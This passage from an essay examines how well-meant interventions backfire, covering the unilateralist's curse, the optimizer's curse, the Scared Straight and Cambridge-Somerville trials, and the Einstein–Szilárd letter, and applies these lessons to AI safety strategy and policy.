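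An invented example shows the kind of estimate he has in mind. If 1,000 people work on alignment and 100,000 work on building AI, one more alignment researcher adds a thousandth to the alignment effort. Even if a tenth of that person's work also helps to build AI, it adds only a millionth to the building effort. For the harm to outweigh the benefit, a given percentage increase in the building effort would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad as the same percentage increase in alignment is good. One reader objected that headcounts may mislead. If safety researchers are right about where AI is heading and the rest of the field is wrong, they could accidentally contribute far more to building it than their share of the headcount. That is a fair correction to the estimate, but it would have to be very large to reverse the conclusion.

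Christiano grants that perhaps half of all well-meant actions make the world worse in hindsight. This is Greaves's simple cluelessness, and it gives no reason to act differently. Christiano and DiGiovanni disagree about whether an estimate is useful if it covers only the effects we can name. For the far future, DiGiovanni has the stronger case, since nobody has explained why the unnamed effects should be small or balanced. But the same ignorance applies to doing nothing, so it can't be a reason to prefer doing nothing. For a plan that should show its main effects within a few decades, Christiano's method is more useful, and a critic who claims that the plan will backfire should be willing to explain how, with rough numbers.

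But he makes an exception for people trying to gain political power or influence, or to undermine someone else's plans. They intend to affect others, so the argument that large accidental effects are rare doesn't apply to them. A campaign strong enough to change what a government does about AI can also do serious damage if the campaigners are wrong. He is also sympathetic to extreme caution in work on dangerous diseases, where it seems easier to make things worse than better.

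Much of what people do for AI safety falls under the exception for power and influence. A law does, and so does a company founded to change how its rivals behave, but a technical paper usually doesn't. People whose plans fall under the exception can't rely on a general presumption that good intentions rarely cause great harm. They have to estimate the harm, preferably with help from someone who doesn't share their hopes, because when any of several people could go ahead alone, the person who does is likely to have the most optimistic estimate.

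## When any one of several people can act alone

When the most optimistic person in a group can act without the others' consent, harmful actions happen too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm", which is a clear example of the "worth a try" argument. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

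### How the errors add up

In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, everyone wants the same thing, the common good, and the value of the act doesn't depend on who does it. Each person estimates that value with a random error. The errors are independent of each other and no more likely to be too high than too low. Anyone whose estimate is above zero goes ahead, and one person is enough. If each of N people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the probability that the act happens is

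P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 10%, each person judges correctly nine times out of ten. The chance that all five members of a group do so is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the harmful act happens with probability 41%. That probability rises to 65% with ten people and 88% with twenty, even if nobody in the group is selfish or reckless.

The value of p depends on how bad the act is compared with the size of people's errors. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, an act with a true value of −1 looks good to 16% of people, so among four people there is about a 50% chance that it looks good to at least one. An act with a value of −3 looks good to about one person in 700, but if the errors are three times as large, it also looks good to 16%. Informed people disagree enormously about AI, so even a very harmful plan may look good to somebody.

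The opposite mistake is too rare to make up for this, because a good act fails to happen only if all five people wrongly reject it, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If any one person can veto the act, the figures are reversed, and the group blocks 41% of good acts. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse* (Davis, 2020) makes the same point about people who stop others from acting. A voluntary pause by all AI developers also has this weakness, because any one of them can end it.

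The table compares four ways for five people to decide, each with a 10% chance of error.

| Who decides | Harmful act happens | Good act is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can act | 41% | 0.001% |
| One person, chosen in advance | 10% | 10% |
| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one person can veto | 0.001% | 41% |

If good and harmful proposals are equally common, five people who can each act alone make the wrong choice about 20% of the time, twice as often as any one of them would.

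The effect is weaker if people tend to make the same mistakes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) gives a formula for groups whose judgments are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores that underlie people's judgments, the probability of the harmful act falls from 41% to 29% among five people and from 65% to 40% among ten. If everyone always makes the same errors, the probability is 10% for a group of any size. But shared errors also make voting less useful. At a correlation of 0.5, a majority of five approves a harmful act 5.5% of the time, compared with 0.9% when judgments are independent.

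Li and Hai measured such correlations among 28 language models and found an average of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. Repeated answers from the same model had a correlation close to 1, so asking it five times is hardly better than asking once. People who have read the same arguments about AI and work in the same few organisations probably share many errors too. If so, the simple formula overstates how often at least one of them will act wrongly, but a vote among them also protects less against mistakes than it would if their errors were independent.

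### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

The *winner's curse* is the same problem in an auction. If the bidders' estimates of an item's value are right on average, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and will pay too much. A careful bidder therefore asks what the item is worth if everyone else thinks it is worth less, and bids below the original estimate.

Many people don't reason this way. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes experiments by Holt and Sherman in which buyers made offers to a seller who knew more than they did. A seller who accepts a low offer reveals that the item isn't worth much. Buyers who overlooked this offered 3.78 on average when the best offer was about 3.00. In a version where the same oversight makes people too cautious, they offered 0.74 when the best offer was about 1.00. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post on the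 game theory of the problem, cites more encouraging research, which found that firms bid very rationally in US federal auctions. Those firms lose their own money if they bid too much, but people who start AI interventions may never find out they were wrong, and others bear most of the harm.

One person who chooses among several plans can make a similar mistake. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option that looks best will usually disappoint, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose that three options are all worth exactly zero and that the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will then be 0.85 on average. With ten options it will be 1.54. The disappointment is smaller if the options really differ, because the best-looking option is then more often the best one. If the true values of three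 options are one unit apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected after finding an error in their simulation.)

The two problems can add up. Suppose ten people each have ten ideas, all worth zero, and each person picks the idea that looks best. If the most enthusiastic of the ten then goes ahead, the chosen plan has the highest of a hundred estimates, which overstates its value by about 2.5 standard deviations.

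Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards what similar projects usually achieve, and to move the rough estimates furthest. Suppose the true values of past projects are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An estimate with an error of the same size should then be halved, and one with an error twice as large should be cut to a fifth. This reduces an estimate of +4 for a well-studied project to 2, and an estimate of +6 for a speculative one to 1.2, so the well-studied project becomes the better choice. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where the probabilities needed for this correction would come from. This is a serious problem for AI interventions, which have almost no record of past results. But it is still clear which way to move the estimates, even when we don't know how far.

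Experts often leave the correction out. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions in a leading management journal, and all but two used a method that tends to overstate the benefits because it omits the correction.

### What a person in this position can do

The most direct remedy is to share evidence before anyone acts. If five people average their independent estimates, an act with a true value of −1 looks good to the group only 1.3% of the time, whereas there is a 58% chance that at least one of them would have gone ahead alone. But the people who could act may not know about each other, and they may still disagree after a long discussion. Sharing evidence can also be dangerous. For example, scientists who have found a way to make a virus more contagious can't consult everyone without spreading the method.

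People can also leave the decision to a group or an institution while keeping their own opinion. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) until they had discussed its safety. They kept to the moratorium until February 1975, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for the research. Bostrom and colleagues note that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias towards action. A majority vote does much better because it also cancels out individual errors. If a vote isn't possible, they suggest imagining one and acting only if a majority would have been in favour.

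Deciding who should vote is harder. People who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who have the means will be skewed in its favour. In AI, a vote among the people able to build the most powerful systems would leave out those who stayed away because they thought the work too dangerous. A wider vote could include everyone affected, but they may not know enough to judge.

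Someone who can't communicate with the others can still learn from their inaction. Suppose an act is equally likely to be good or harmful, each of five people judges correctly 90% of the time, and only one of them has a favourable impression. If the other four would have acted on a favourable impression, their inaction means that all four think the act is harmful, and the odds are 729 to 1 that they are right. Even without knowing that the others have declined, each person should require a higher estimate of the act's value before acting. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, the threshold is zero when only one person can act, 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error when two can, and 1 standard deviation when four can.

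*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that if everyone holds back because the others haven't acted, the inaction no longer shows what anyone thinks, so each person has a reason to trust their own judgment again. The mathematical solution is for each person with a favourable impression to act only some of the time, with a probability of about 50% in the example with five people. The harmful act then happens 23% of the time instead of 41%, and the group misses 5% of good acts. The chance of the harmful act stays below about 24% however large the group becomes.

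So the curse is much milder among people who allow for it. But these five still choose wrongly about 14% of the time, compared with 10% if they let one person decide and 0.9% if they vote. When people can talk to each other, careful private reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for doing so.

### The case for lone dissenters

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice might have done more harm than good if people had always followed it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, calls it "embarrassing for our argumentation" that Galileo apparently should have obeyed the Church. The published version discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong.

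The writers offer several explanations. People may remember the dissenters who succeeded and forget those who did damage. The many people who defied authority for the sake of science were in effect making one large bet on its benefits, and humanity may have been lucky that it paid off. Or the pressure to conform may have been so strong that the unilateralist's curse brought the amount of independent action closer to the right level. In that case, removing the curse but not the pressure could make things worse.

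Suppose we change the example so that only one in ten people who favour an act dare to go ahead. Among five people, a harmful act then happens 5% of the time and a good one only 38%. This group already loses far more from timidity than from rashness, so advice to be more cautious would make its decisions worse.

Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that this is still the normal situation. People who act alone risk punishment, lost funding and their friends' disapproval, and better ideas are hard to find. His examples of dissenters who did good include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. He thinks that anyone who wants to stop a plan should point to a specific harm rather than appeal to a general rule in favour of conformity.

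The model doesn't cover some of these examples because the people involved didn't share a goal. Slaveholders who opposed Tubman weren't impartially estimating the common good. As one reader of Hornbein's post noted, many of the officials who kept quiet about the Pentagon Papers were involved in what the papers revealed. Their silence was therefore weak evidence that the leak would do harm. Semmelweis is a better example for Hornbein, since other doctors also wanted their patients to live. But a hospital could try handwashing, count the deaths and stop if they didn't fall.

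Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for testing, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. If such checks stop 95% of harmful proposals, the 41% in the example falls to 2%. Markets work similarly, since most new businesses fail without doing much damage and a few are very valuable.

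Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, where nobody has built reliable checks, and he lists future AI under all three. Hornbein's historical examples are a poor guide for such cases, because most were acts that society could correct or that did limited damage when they failed. Bostrom and colleagues have the stronger case for AI plans whose effects would be hard to undo, such as publishing a dangerous method or founding a rival laboratory. Someone considering such a plan should find out whether other capable people have rejected it, and why.

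Other people's inaction is strong evidence against a plan if they considered it seriously, wanted the same outcome and were free to act. It is much weaker evidence if they never thought of the plan, couldn't have carried it out or were afraid of losing their jobs. When a lone employee considers resigning publicly, as debated in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), colleagues' silence may reflect their salaries as much as their judgment. The employee can still ask people outside the company, who have less to lose by agreeing.

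## Scared Straight: a crime prevention programme that raised crime

In the 1970s, a group of men serving life sentences in a New Jersey prison began giving talks to visiting teenagers who were delinquent or seemed likely to become so. The prisoners talked aggressively about prison life, often with exaggerated stories of rape and murder. The programme became known as Scared Straight, and its supporters expected anyone who saw a prison up close to stay out of trouble.

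The downside of Scared Straight looked limited. A similar programme in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant, the prisoners could do something useful, and a talk that didn't work seemed to waste only an afternoon of a teenager's time. In 1979 a television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. More than 30 jurisdictions in the United States soon copied the programme, and prisons in Australia, Britain, Norway and Canada also ran similar visits.

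The film-makers had no comparison group, so they couldn't know what the 17 would have done without the visit. The criminologist James Finckenauer later ran a randomised trial of the New Jersey programme. Within six months, 41% of the teenagers who visited the prison had committed a new offence, compared with 11% of those who did not visit. At a steady rate, about 6% of those who did not visit would have offended within three months, and about 94% would have stayed out of trouble, which matches the success rate in the film. The match is partly luck, because some of Finckenauer's sample were not delinquents.

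### Nine trials

In *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013) reviewed all nine trials they could find that compared prison visits with no programme. The trials were reported between 1967 and 1992 and had 946 participants, almost all boys, in eight US states. Eight research teams said they had assigned participants at random, and the ninth assigned them to the two groups alternately. Seven trials had usable figures on how many participants in each group reoffended, and the table gives their results at the first follow-up.

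| Trial | After a visit | No visit | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 (1.11–12.67) |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 (0.61–3.77) |
| Michigan, 1979 | 0.69 offences each | 0.47 offences each | 1.05 (0.54–2.07) |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 (0.44–2.66) |
| Texas, 1981 | 36% | 28% | 1.48 (0.57–3.83) |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 (1.65–18.02) |
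| California, 1983 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 (0.86–5.09) |
| All seven | | | 1.72 (1.13–2.62) |

The odds of reoffending are the number of people who reoffend divided by the number who don't. The odds ratio divides the odds in the visit group by the odds in the control group, so a figure above 1 means the visits did harm. If 30% of a group would have reoffended without the visits, an odds ratio of 1.72 means that about 42% would reoffend with them, with an interval from 33% to 53%.

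Only two of the seven trials show statistically significant harm on their own, so a researcher who had run any one of the other five would have reported no clear effect. But all seven point towards harm. If the visits made no difference, seven trials would all point the same way less than 2% of the time.

The trials have many faults. In New Jersey, three of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers didn't follow the random assignment. The researchers in the second Michigan trial dropped the boys who didn't turn up. Without those two trials the pooled odds ratio is 1.68, so the result doesn't depend on them. Most of the reports don't explain how the randomisation worked, and follow-up was usually short. In Texas the boys' own accounts of their behaviour favoured the programme, but the court records favoured the controls. Two of the reviewers disclose that they had published an earlier finding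 of harm.

Surveys and attitude scales would have misled anyone who relied on them to judge the programme. In Illinois, all the participants, parents and teachers who answered surveys supported it. In California, the visits improved the boys' attitudes on all eight of the evaluator's scales, but more of the boys were then arrested.

The first Michigan trial, reported eight years before the New Jersey programme began, found that visits more than doubled reoffending. The programme's founders may not have known this, because the report was a brief internal document from the state's corrections department that hardly commented on the result. A trial of sixty boys was too small to settle the matter, but its result was a good reason to run another trial before 30 jurisdictions copied the idea.

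Later evidence did little to stop the programmes. After the California trial, officials ended the evaluation and kept the programme. In 2003 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to offer prison tours to pupils at risk of committing crimes, although evaluators in the state had advised against such tours in 1979. Arnold Shapiro, who produced the original film, later created a series about the visits that became the highest rated in its channel's history. Shapiro objects that the programmes have changed since the trials, which is possible. But the results didn't improve between 1967 and 1983, and the reviewers reasonably think that anyone who runs a new version should have to show that it is safe.

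### Why a prison visit might cause crime

None of the trials measured the mechanism by which a prison visit might lead teenagers to crime. Evaluators of a programme in Oklahoma doubted there was one. They thought that if two hours in a prison are too short to turn a teenager away from crime, it is simplistic to say they can push one into it. A randomised trial can show that a programme does harm without showing why, but it is difficult to predict which other programmes will backfire without knowing the reason.

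The best-supported candidate explanation for the increase in crime is *deviancy training*, in which teenagers encourage each other's bad behaviour when adults bring them together. *When interventions harm* (Dishion, McCord and Poulin, 1999) described two controlled experiments in which group programmes increased problem behaviour. In 2001, Poulin, Dishion and Burraston reported that putting high-risk teenagers into groups led to more smoking and delinquency over three years, especially among those least delinquent at the start. *Deviancy training* (Gottfredson, 2010) found the same process in an after-school programme, mostly during the less structured activities.

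Prison visits also bring delinquents together, often 15 or 20 at a time, so the explanation fits, but nobody has tested it there. In the Texas trial, 39% of the boys who received counselling and never went to the prison reoffended, slightly more than among the boys who only made the visit. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they don't support the idea that something about the prison itself caused the harm.

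### Five years of help

An earlier and far more generous programme had a similar result. Richard Cabot, a physician and Harvard professor, believed that a steady adult friend could keep a boy out of trouble. In the 1930s, a foundation he had set up put $500,000 into testing this in the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in Massachusetts, which Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022) describe in *Cohort Profile*. Psychologists rated 650 boys aged 5 to 13 on 142 characteristics and sorted them into 325 matched pairs. A coin toss decided which boy in each pair got a counsellor. The counsellors visited about twice a month for an average of five and a half years, tutored the boys, took them on trips and advised their families. The other boys received nothing. Wartime shortages reduced the sample to 253 pairs in 1942.

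Follow-ups in 1948 and 1956 found no significant effect on crime. In the late 1970s the criminologist Joan McCord traced 98% of the men, who were by then around 47. *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981) reports how many had been convicted of a serious crime, had died before 35, or had been diagnosed with alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. At least one of these applied to 42% of the men who had received help and 32% of those who had not. That difference amounts to about 25 more men in a group of 253.

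McCord first thought the programme had raised the boys' hopes without giving them the means to fulfil them. She later found that much of the harm was to boys who had gone to summer camp, which suggests deviancy training. But the counsellors chose who went to camp, and may have picked boys already heading for trouble.

The evidence of harm is weaker here than for Scared Straight. It comes from one experiment and appeared only at the third follow-up, when McCord looked at many outcomes. The coin tosses had also left the groups slightly unequal. The boys who got help were a little worse off at the start on 19 of 20 measures, and 78 of them had absent fathers, compared with 58 of the controls. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality 72 Years*, followed the men to about the age of 90 and found no significant difference in deaths.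 By their count, 18 of the helped men and 14 of the controls had died before 40, a gap that could easily be chance. The experiment does show fairly clearly that years of expensive, kindly attention didn't reduce crime.

Without a control group, nobody would have suspected harm in either programme. More than half of Cabot's boys reached middle age with none of the bad outcomes McCord tracked, and a director could have presented that as a success.

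### How often do social programmes do harm?

*When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) was the first systematic search for harmful effects across crime prevention, using 15 reviews that covered 574 studies. It is hard to estimate from such a search what share of programmes do harm. Even if no programme had any effect, about 14 of the 574 studies (2.5%) would show significant harm by chance under the usual statistical standard. Small trials also miss most real harm. If a programme raises reoffending from 30% to 42%, a trial with 50 people in each group will detect the increase only about a quarter of the time. A reliable test needs about 250 people in each group, and the largest prison-visit trial had 227 in total.

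Suppose that 100 of 1,000 programmes do harm of that size, the other 900 have no effect, and each gets one small trial. About 24 of the harmful programmes and 22 of the ineffective ones will show statistically significant harm. The apparent rate of harm is then under 5% when the true rate is 10%, and nearly half of the programmes that appear harmful are not. Any general figure therefore deserves caution. The organisation 3ie, which funds and catalogues evaluations, rates its confidence in the review by Welsh and Rocque as "low" and in the one by Petrosino and colleagues as "high".

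The better figures are for particular kinds of programme. Petrosino and colleagues cite two broader reviews that include prison-visit programmes, one covering 11 programmes and the other 15 evaluations. Both found more reoffending among participants, by about 7 percentage points if half would have reoffended anyway. On the same assumption, the increase in the seven trials would be 13 points. So harm appears to be the normal result of prison visits, though its size is uncertain. But nobody can apply these figures to a tutoring scheme, let alone to an AI law.

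### A heavy tail of harm

The rate also doesn't show how bad the worst cases are. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, relies on the observation that the best charities do many times more good than typical ones. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. In *Counterproductive Altruism*, Kokotajlo and Oprea argue that the reasons to expect a heavy tail of benefit are also reasons to expect a heavy tail of harm.

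If Kokotajlo and Oprea are right, people can't judge a type of intervention by its successes. For example, if 99 projects each do 1 unit of good and the hundredth does 200 units of harm, the class is worth −101, even though almost everyone who looks at one project will see a success. The value of the class is then far from the value of its best member, whereas the philosopher William MacAskill had suggested that the two are close. Kokotajlo and Oprea think that whole classes such as foreign aid or billionaire philanthropy could do net harm because of a few very bad projects, and that stopping a very harmful project can be as valuable as starting a very good one.

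Michael Dickens (2025) found in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law* that cost-effectiveness estimates for 93 global health interventions fit a heavy-tailed curve. That curve covers only positive values, so it excludes harmful programmes and can't provide evidence about them.

Kokotajlo and Oprea argue more generally that a project's effect is the product of many factors, and that multiplying many uncertain factors produces extreme results. This is true, but the result can be extremely harmful only if at least one factor can be negative. When a charity hands out bednets, the number of nets and the share of people who use them can't be negative. A programme that tries to change behaviour has a factor that can be negative, because people may do the opposite of what was intended. The argument is therefore much stronger for plans that depend on the reactions of teenagers,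 voters or rival companies than for plans that deliver goods.

Even then, the break-even test applies. A heavy tail of harm makes a plan bad on average only if harm is more likely than benefit or tends to be larger.

A second argument concerns crowding out, as when the medical student's first aid kept a doctor from the injured pedestrian. The loss can be as large as the hoped-for benefit, but it can't exceed the value of the goal, so crowding out can't produce the most worrying cases, where the harm is many times the possible benefit.

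Scared Straight's harm per dollar fits the idea of a heavy tail better than its modest odds ratio suggests. At the Maryland price, 100 visits cost less than $100, and at the pooled odds ratio they would lead about 12 more teenagers to reoffend, or one for every $8. Cabot's foundation spent about $20,000 for each extra man with a bad outcome, when a dollar was worth much more. The two programmes' harm per dollar differs more than a thousandfold, though the outcomes aren't the same and two programmes can't establish the shape of a distribution. The low price of prison visits made them look safe and also made a harmful programme easy to copy.

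### What AI policy lacks

Researchers could find the harm in these programmes because they could assign people at random, and because other teams could repeat the prison-visit trials in other states. Any prison could also cancel the next visit, sparing the teenagers who had not yet come. A few AI interventions are similar. For example, an oversubscribed training course for safety researchers could admit applicants by lottery and, ten years later, compare the careers of those it admitted with the careers of those it turned away.

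Most AI policy is different because a national law applies to every company in the country at once, which leaves no comparison group. Repealing the law doesn't necessarily reverse what companies and foreign governments did in response. Its supporters will have at best one uncontrolled result, which is less evidence than the makers of the 1979 film had from their 17 teenagers. They therefore need to estimate the harm before they start. They also need to say in advance what would make them stop, since many of the people running prison visits carried on even after nine trials.

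## The Einstein–Szilárd letter of 1939

In 1939 Leó Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany when Hitler took power, tried to interest the American government in atomic bombs because he feared that Germany would build them first. Germany never came close, but the United States built the bomb and used it on two Japanese cities. Nobody can rerun the 1940s without Szilárd, so historians have to work out from documents how much difference he made.

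Szilárd had been thinking about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. If one neutron could set off a reaction that released several more, each of those could set off another, and the energy released would grow very fast. He knew of no material that behaved this way until January 1939, when two German chemists reported that neutrons could split uranium atoms. He first responded by asking for secrecy. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014) that Szilárd persuaded physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark not to publish on chain reactions, but Frédéric Joliot in France published anyway. As in the unilateralist's curse, one person who disagreed could undo the restraint of everyone else.

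Szilárd then looked for a government that would listen. In July he and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, drove to Long Island to see Albert Einstein, who said he hadn't thought of the possibility of such a bomb. They first planned to warn Belgium, whose colony in the Congo had the best uranium. But Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised President Roosevelt, offered to take the president a letter if someone more prestigious than Szilárd signed it.

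Einstein (1939), in *Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*, called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". He urged the government to secure uranium ore and speed up research. He thought a single bomb carried by boat might destroy a whole port, but might be too heavy for an aircraft. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. Neither he nor Szilárd wrote what the government should do if Germany turned out not to be building a bomb.

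Einstein and Szilárd reasoned that if the bomb was possible, it was better for a less dangerous power than Nazi Germany to have it first, much as the founders of OpenAI would later argue about AI. Whether this justifies an American project depends on the chance, g, that Germany builds a bomb. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an American bomb does 100 units of good if Germany builds one, because it might deter Hitler, and 30 units of harm if Germany doesn't, because it brings a terrible weapon into the world sooner. The project is then worthwhile if 100·g is more than 30·(1 − g), so g has to be above 23%. But if there is a 90% chance that the Americans would stop in time on learning that Germany had no bomb, the expected harm falls from 30 to 3, and g has to be only about 3%. A small chance of a German bomb can therefore justify the project if someone is likely to stop it when the danger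 passes.

### How much the letter changed

According to Sachs, Roosevelt heard the letter in October 1939 and told an aide, "this requires action". The FDR Library's *Found in the Archives* traces the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, to that order. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History has "no doubt that the Einstein-Szilard letter was vital".

The letter had little immediate effect. Roosevelt set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which approved $6,000 for uranium and graphite so that Szilárd and Enrico Fermi could continue their experiments, whereas the Manhattan Project later cost $2 billion. In November the committee recommended buying uranium oxide and funding more experiments (Library of Congress, 2020). Einstein sent two more letters in the spring of 1940 to press for action. But Wellerstein told Grace that by about 1941 the Americans had concluded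 that a reactor was probably feasible and a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort.

British research changed their minds. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, not the tons physicists had thought necessary. *Crucial?*, a scholarly article on Britain's contribution, credits this result with making a bomb seem at least remotely possible. A British committee codenamed MAUD developed the idea further. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that a draft of the committee's report reached Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, in July 1941, days after a disappointing report from the US National Academy of Sciences.

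The chairman of the American uranium committee had also received the British findings but didn't pass them on. The physicist Mark Oliphant came from Britain to find out why, and persuaded several leading scientists that a bomb was feasible. Bush then took control of the research away from the committee, and by late 1942 the army was in charge of producing a bomb.

Wellerstein doubts that the bomb would have arrived at a different time without the letter, because he thinks another part of the government would soon have set up a similar committee. He admits that this is speculative and that the committee may have kept some scientists from leaving for other war work. The $6,000 may also have mattered more than its size suggests. It paid for graphite, the material Fermi used in the first self-sustaining reactor in December 1942. Larger graphite reactors later made the plutonium for the Nagasaki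 bomb. But Fermi and Szilárd were already working on the problem before Einstein signed the letter, and the large reactors were built after Bush took over.

Wellerstein has the better case, since the main evidence for the traditional story is that the letter came first. The letter may have delayed the bomb slightly, because Roosevelt created the committee in response to it and the committee's chairman then did not pass on the British report. If the letter barely changed the timing, it deserves little blame for Hiroshima, but it would also have given little protection if Germany had really been building a bomb.

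The fear behind the letter had a much larger effect. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project. Without that spending, there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. Walker and Wellerstein can both be right, because many people besides Szilárd and Einstein shared the fear.

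### What the Allies knew about the German programme

In August 1939 the fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable. German scientists had discovered fission, and in April a German official had gathered a group of scientists to study how to use it. The army took over the group when war broke out. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* that a uranium bomb was beyond Germany's means during the war. They think Germany had a small chance of making a few plutonium bombs if it had started a large, well-organised programme by about the middle of 1940. Germany didn't start one, but Szilárd couldn't have known that it wouldn't.

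Germany never started a program to build a bomb. Nobody in its nuclear project worked out how a bomb would function, which Frisch and Peierls had apparently done in a few days. In early 1942 the German army handed the project to a civilian council because it wanted research that would produce results during the war. By June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, had decided that trying to build a bomb was futile. Germany spent an estimated 10 million marks on nuclear research during the war, about a two-hundredth of what it spent on the V-2 rocket. Popp and colleagues conclude that German scientists never tried to build a bomb, while Walker thinks they did what they could with the resources they had. On either account, the United States had no German rival by June 1942, when the US Army began to take over the American bomb project.

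General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, later explained that he carried on because, "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary", he had to assume that Germany's best scientists had the full support of their government and industry (quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). This is a good reason to start a project but a dangerous rule for continuing one, because the project then goes on until someone proves that a secret rival doesn't exist.

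Groves sent the Alsos mission, an intelligence operation that began in 1943, to follow the Allied armies through Europe and find out how far the Germans had got. By November 1944, more than two years after Speer's decision, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was "not likely to have one in a reasonable time", according to the museum's *The Race for the Bomb*.

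Evidence that was easier to get was available earlier. German physicists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and many of the best-known physicists evidently had time for subjects unrelated to bombs. Peierls read the German journals for the British and found no sign of a crash programme. In August 1942 he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs again reported little to worry about. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account that needs some caution, adds that by that summer a Norwegian informant had told the British that the heavy water made in Norway, which the Germans wanted for reactors, was going to only two addresses, at least one purely academic. The British didn't share this with the Americans, who, according to Popp and colleagues, probably never made a systematic study of the German journals.

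Any of this could have been a deception. In March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, raised that possibility about a German paper that suggested its authors were far behind. But having a few people read journals cost almost nothing compared with a $2 billion project, and Peierls's findings came before most of that money was spent. A more thorough search in 1942 might not have settled the question, but it would have been well worth doing.

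American experts made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they believed they were in a desperate race with the Soviet Union to build long-range missiles (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). In 1961, American intelligence could find only four such Soviet missiles, while the United States had about forty.

### Who could have stopped it

By the time Goudsmit reported, the people in charge already had other uses for the bomb. IEER, an American research institute, dates the first targeting decision to 5 May 1943, when the project's senior committee chose Japan over Germany, partly because the Germans would learn more from a bomb that failed to explode. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a proposal to tell the world about the project with a view to international control, and agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan (Atomic Archive, *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube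 Alloys" Deal*). Meanwhile, "all of our concentration was on Germany," one scientist recalled in IEER's *Always the Target*. Many of the scientists had joined because of the German threat, but the government did not make the project conditional on it.

In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its own bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave the American one. The security service produced a thick file accusing him of spying, most of which he could easily refute, and forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

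Rotblat thought most of his colleagues were content to let others decide how to use their work. Among those who did worry, the most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared that leaving would damage their careers. A single resignation could hardly affect a project that employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and Rotblat couldn't persuade others to leave too because he had been ordered to keep quiet.

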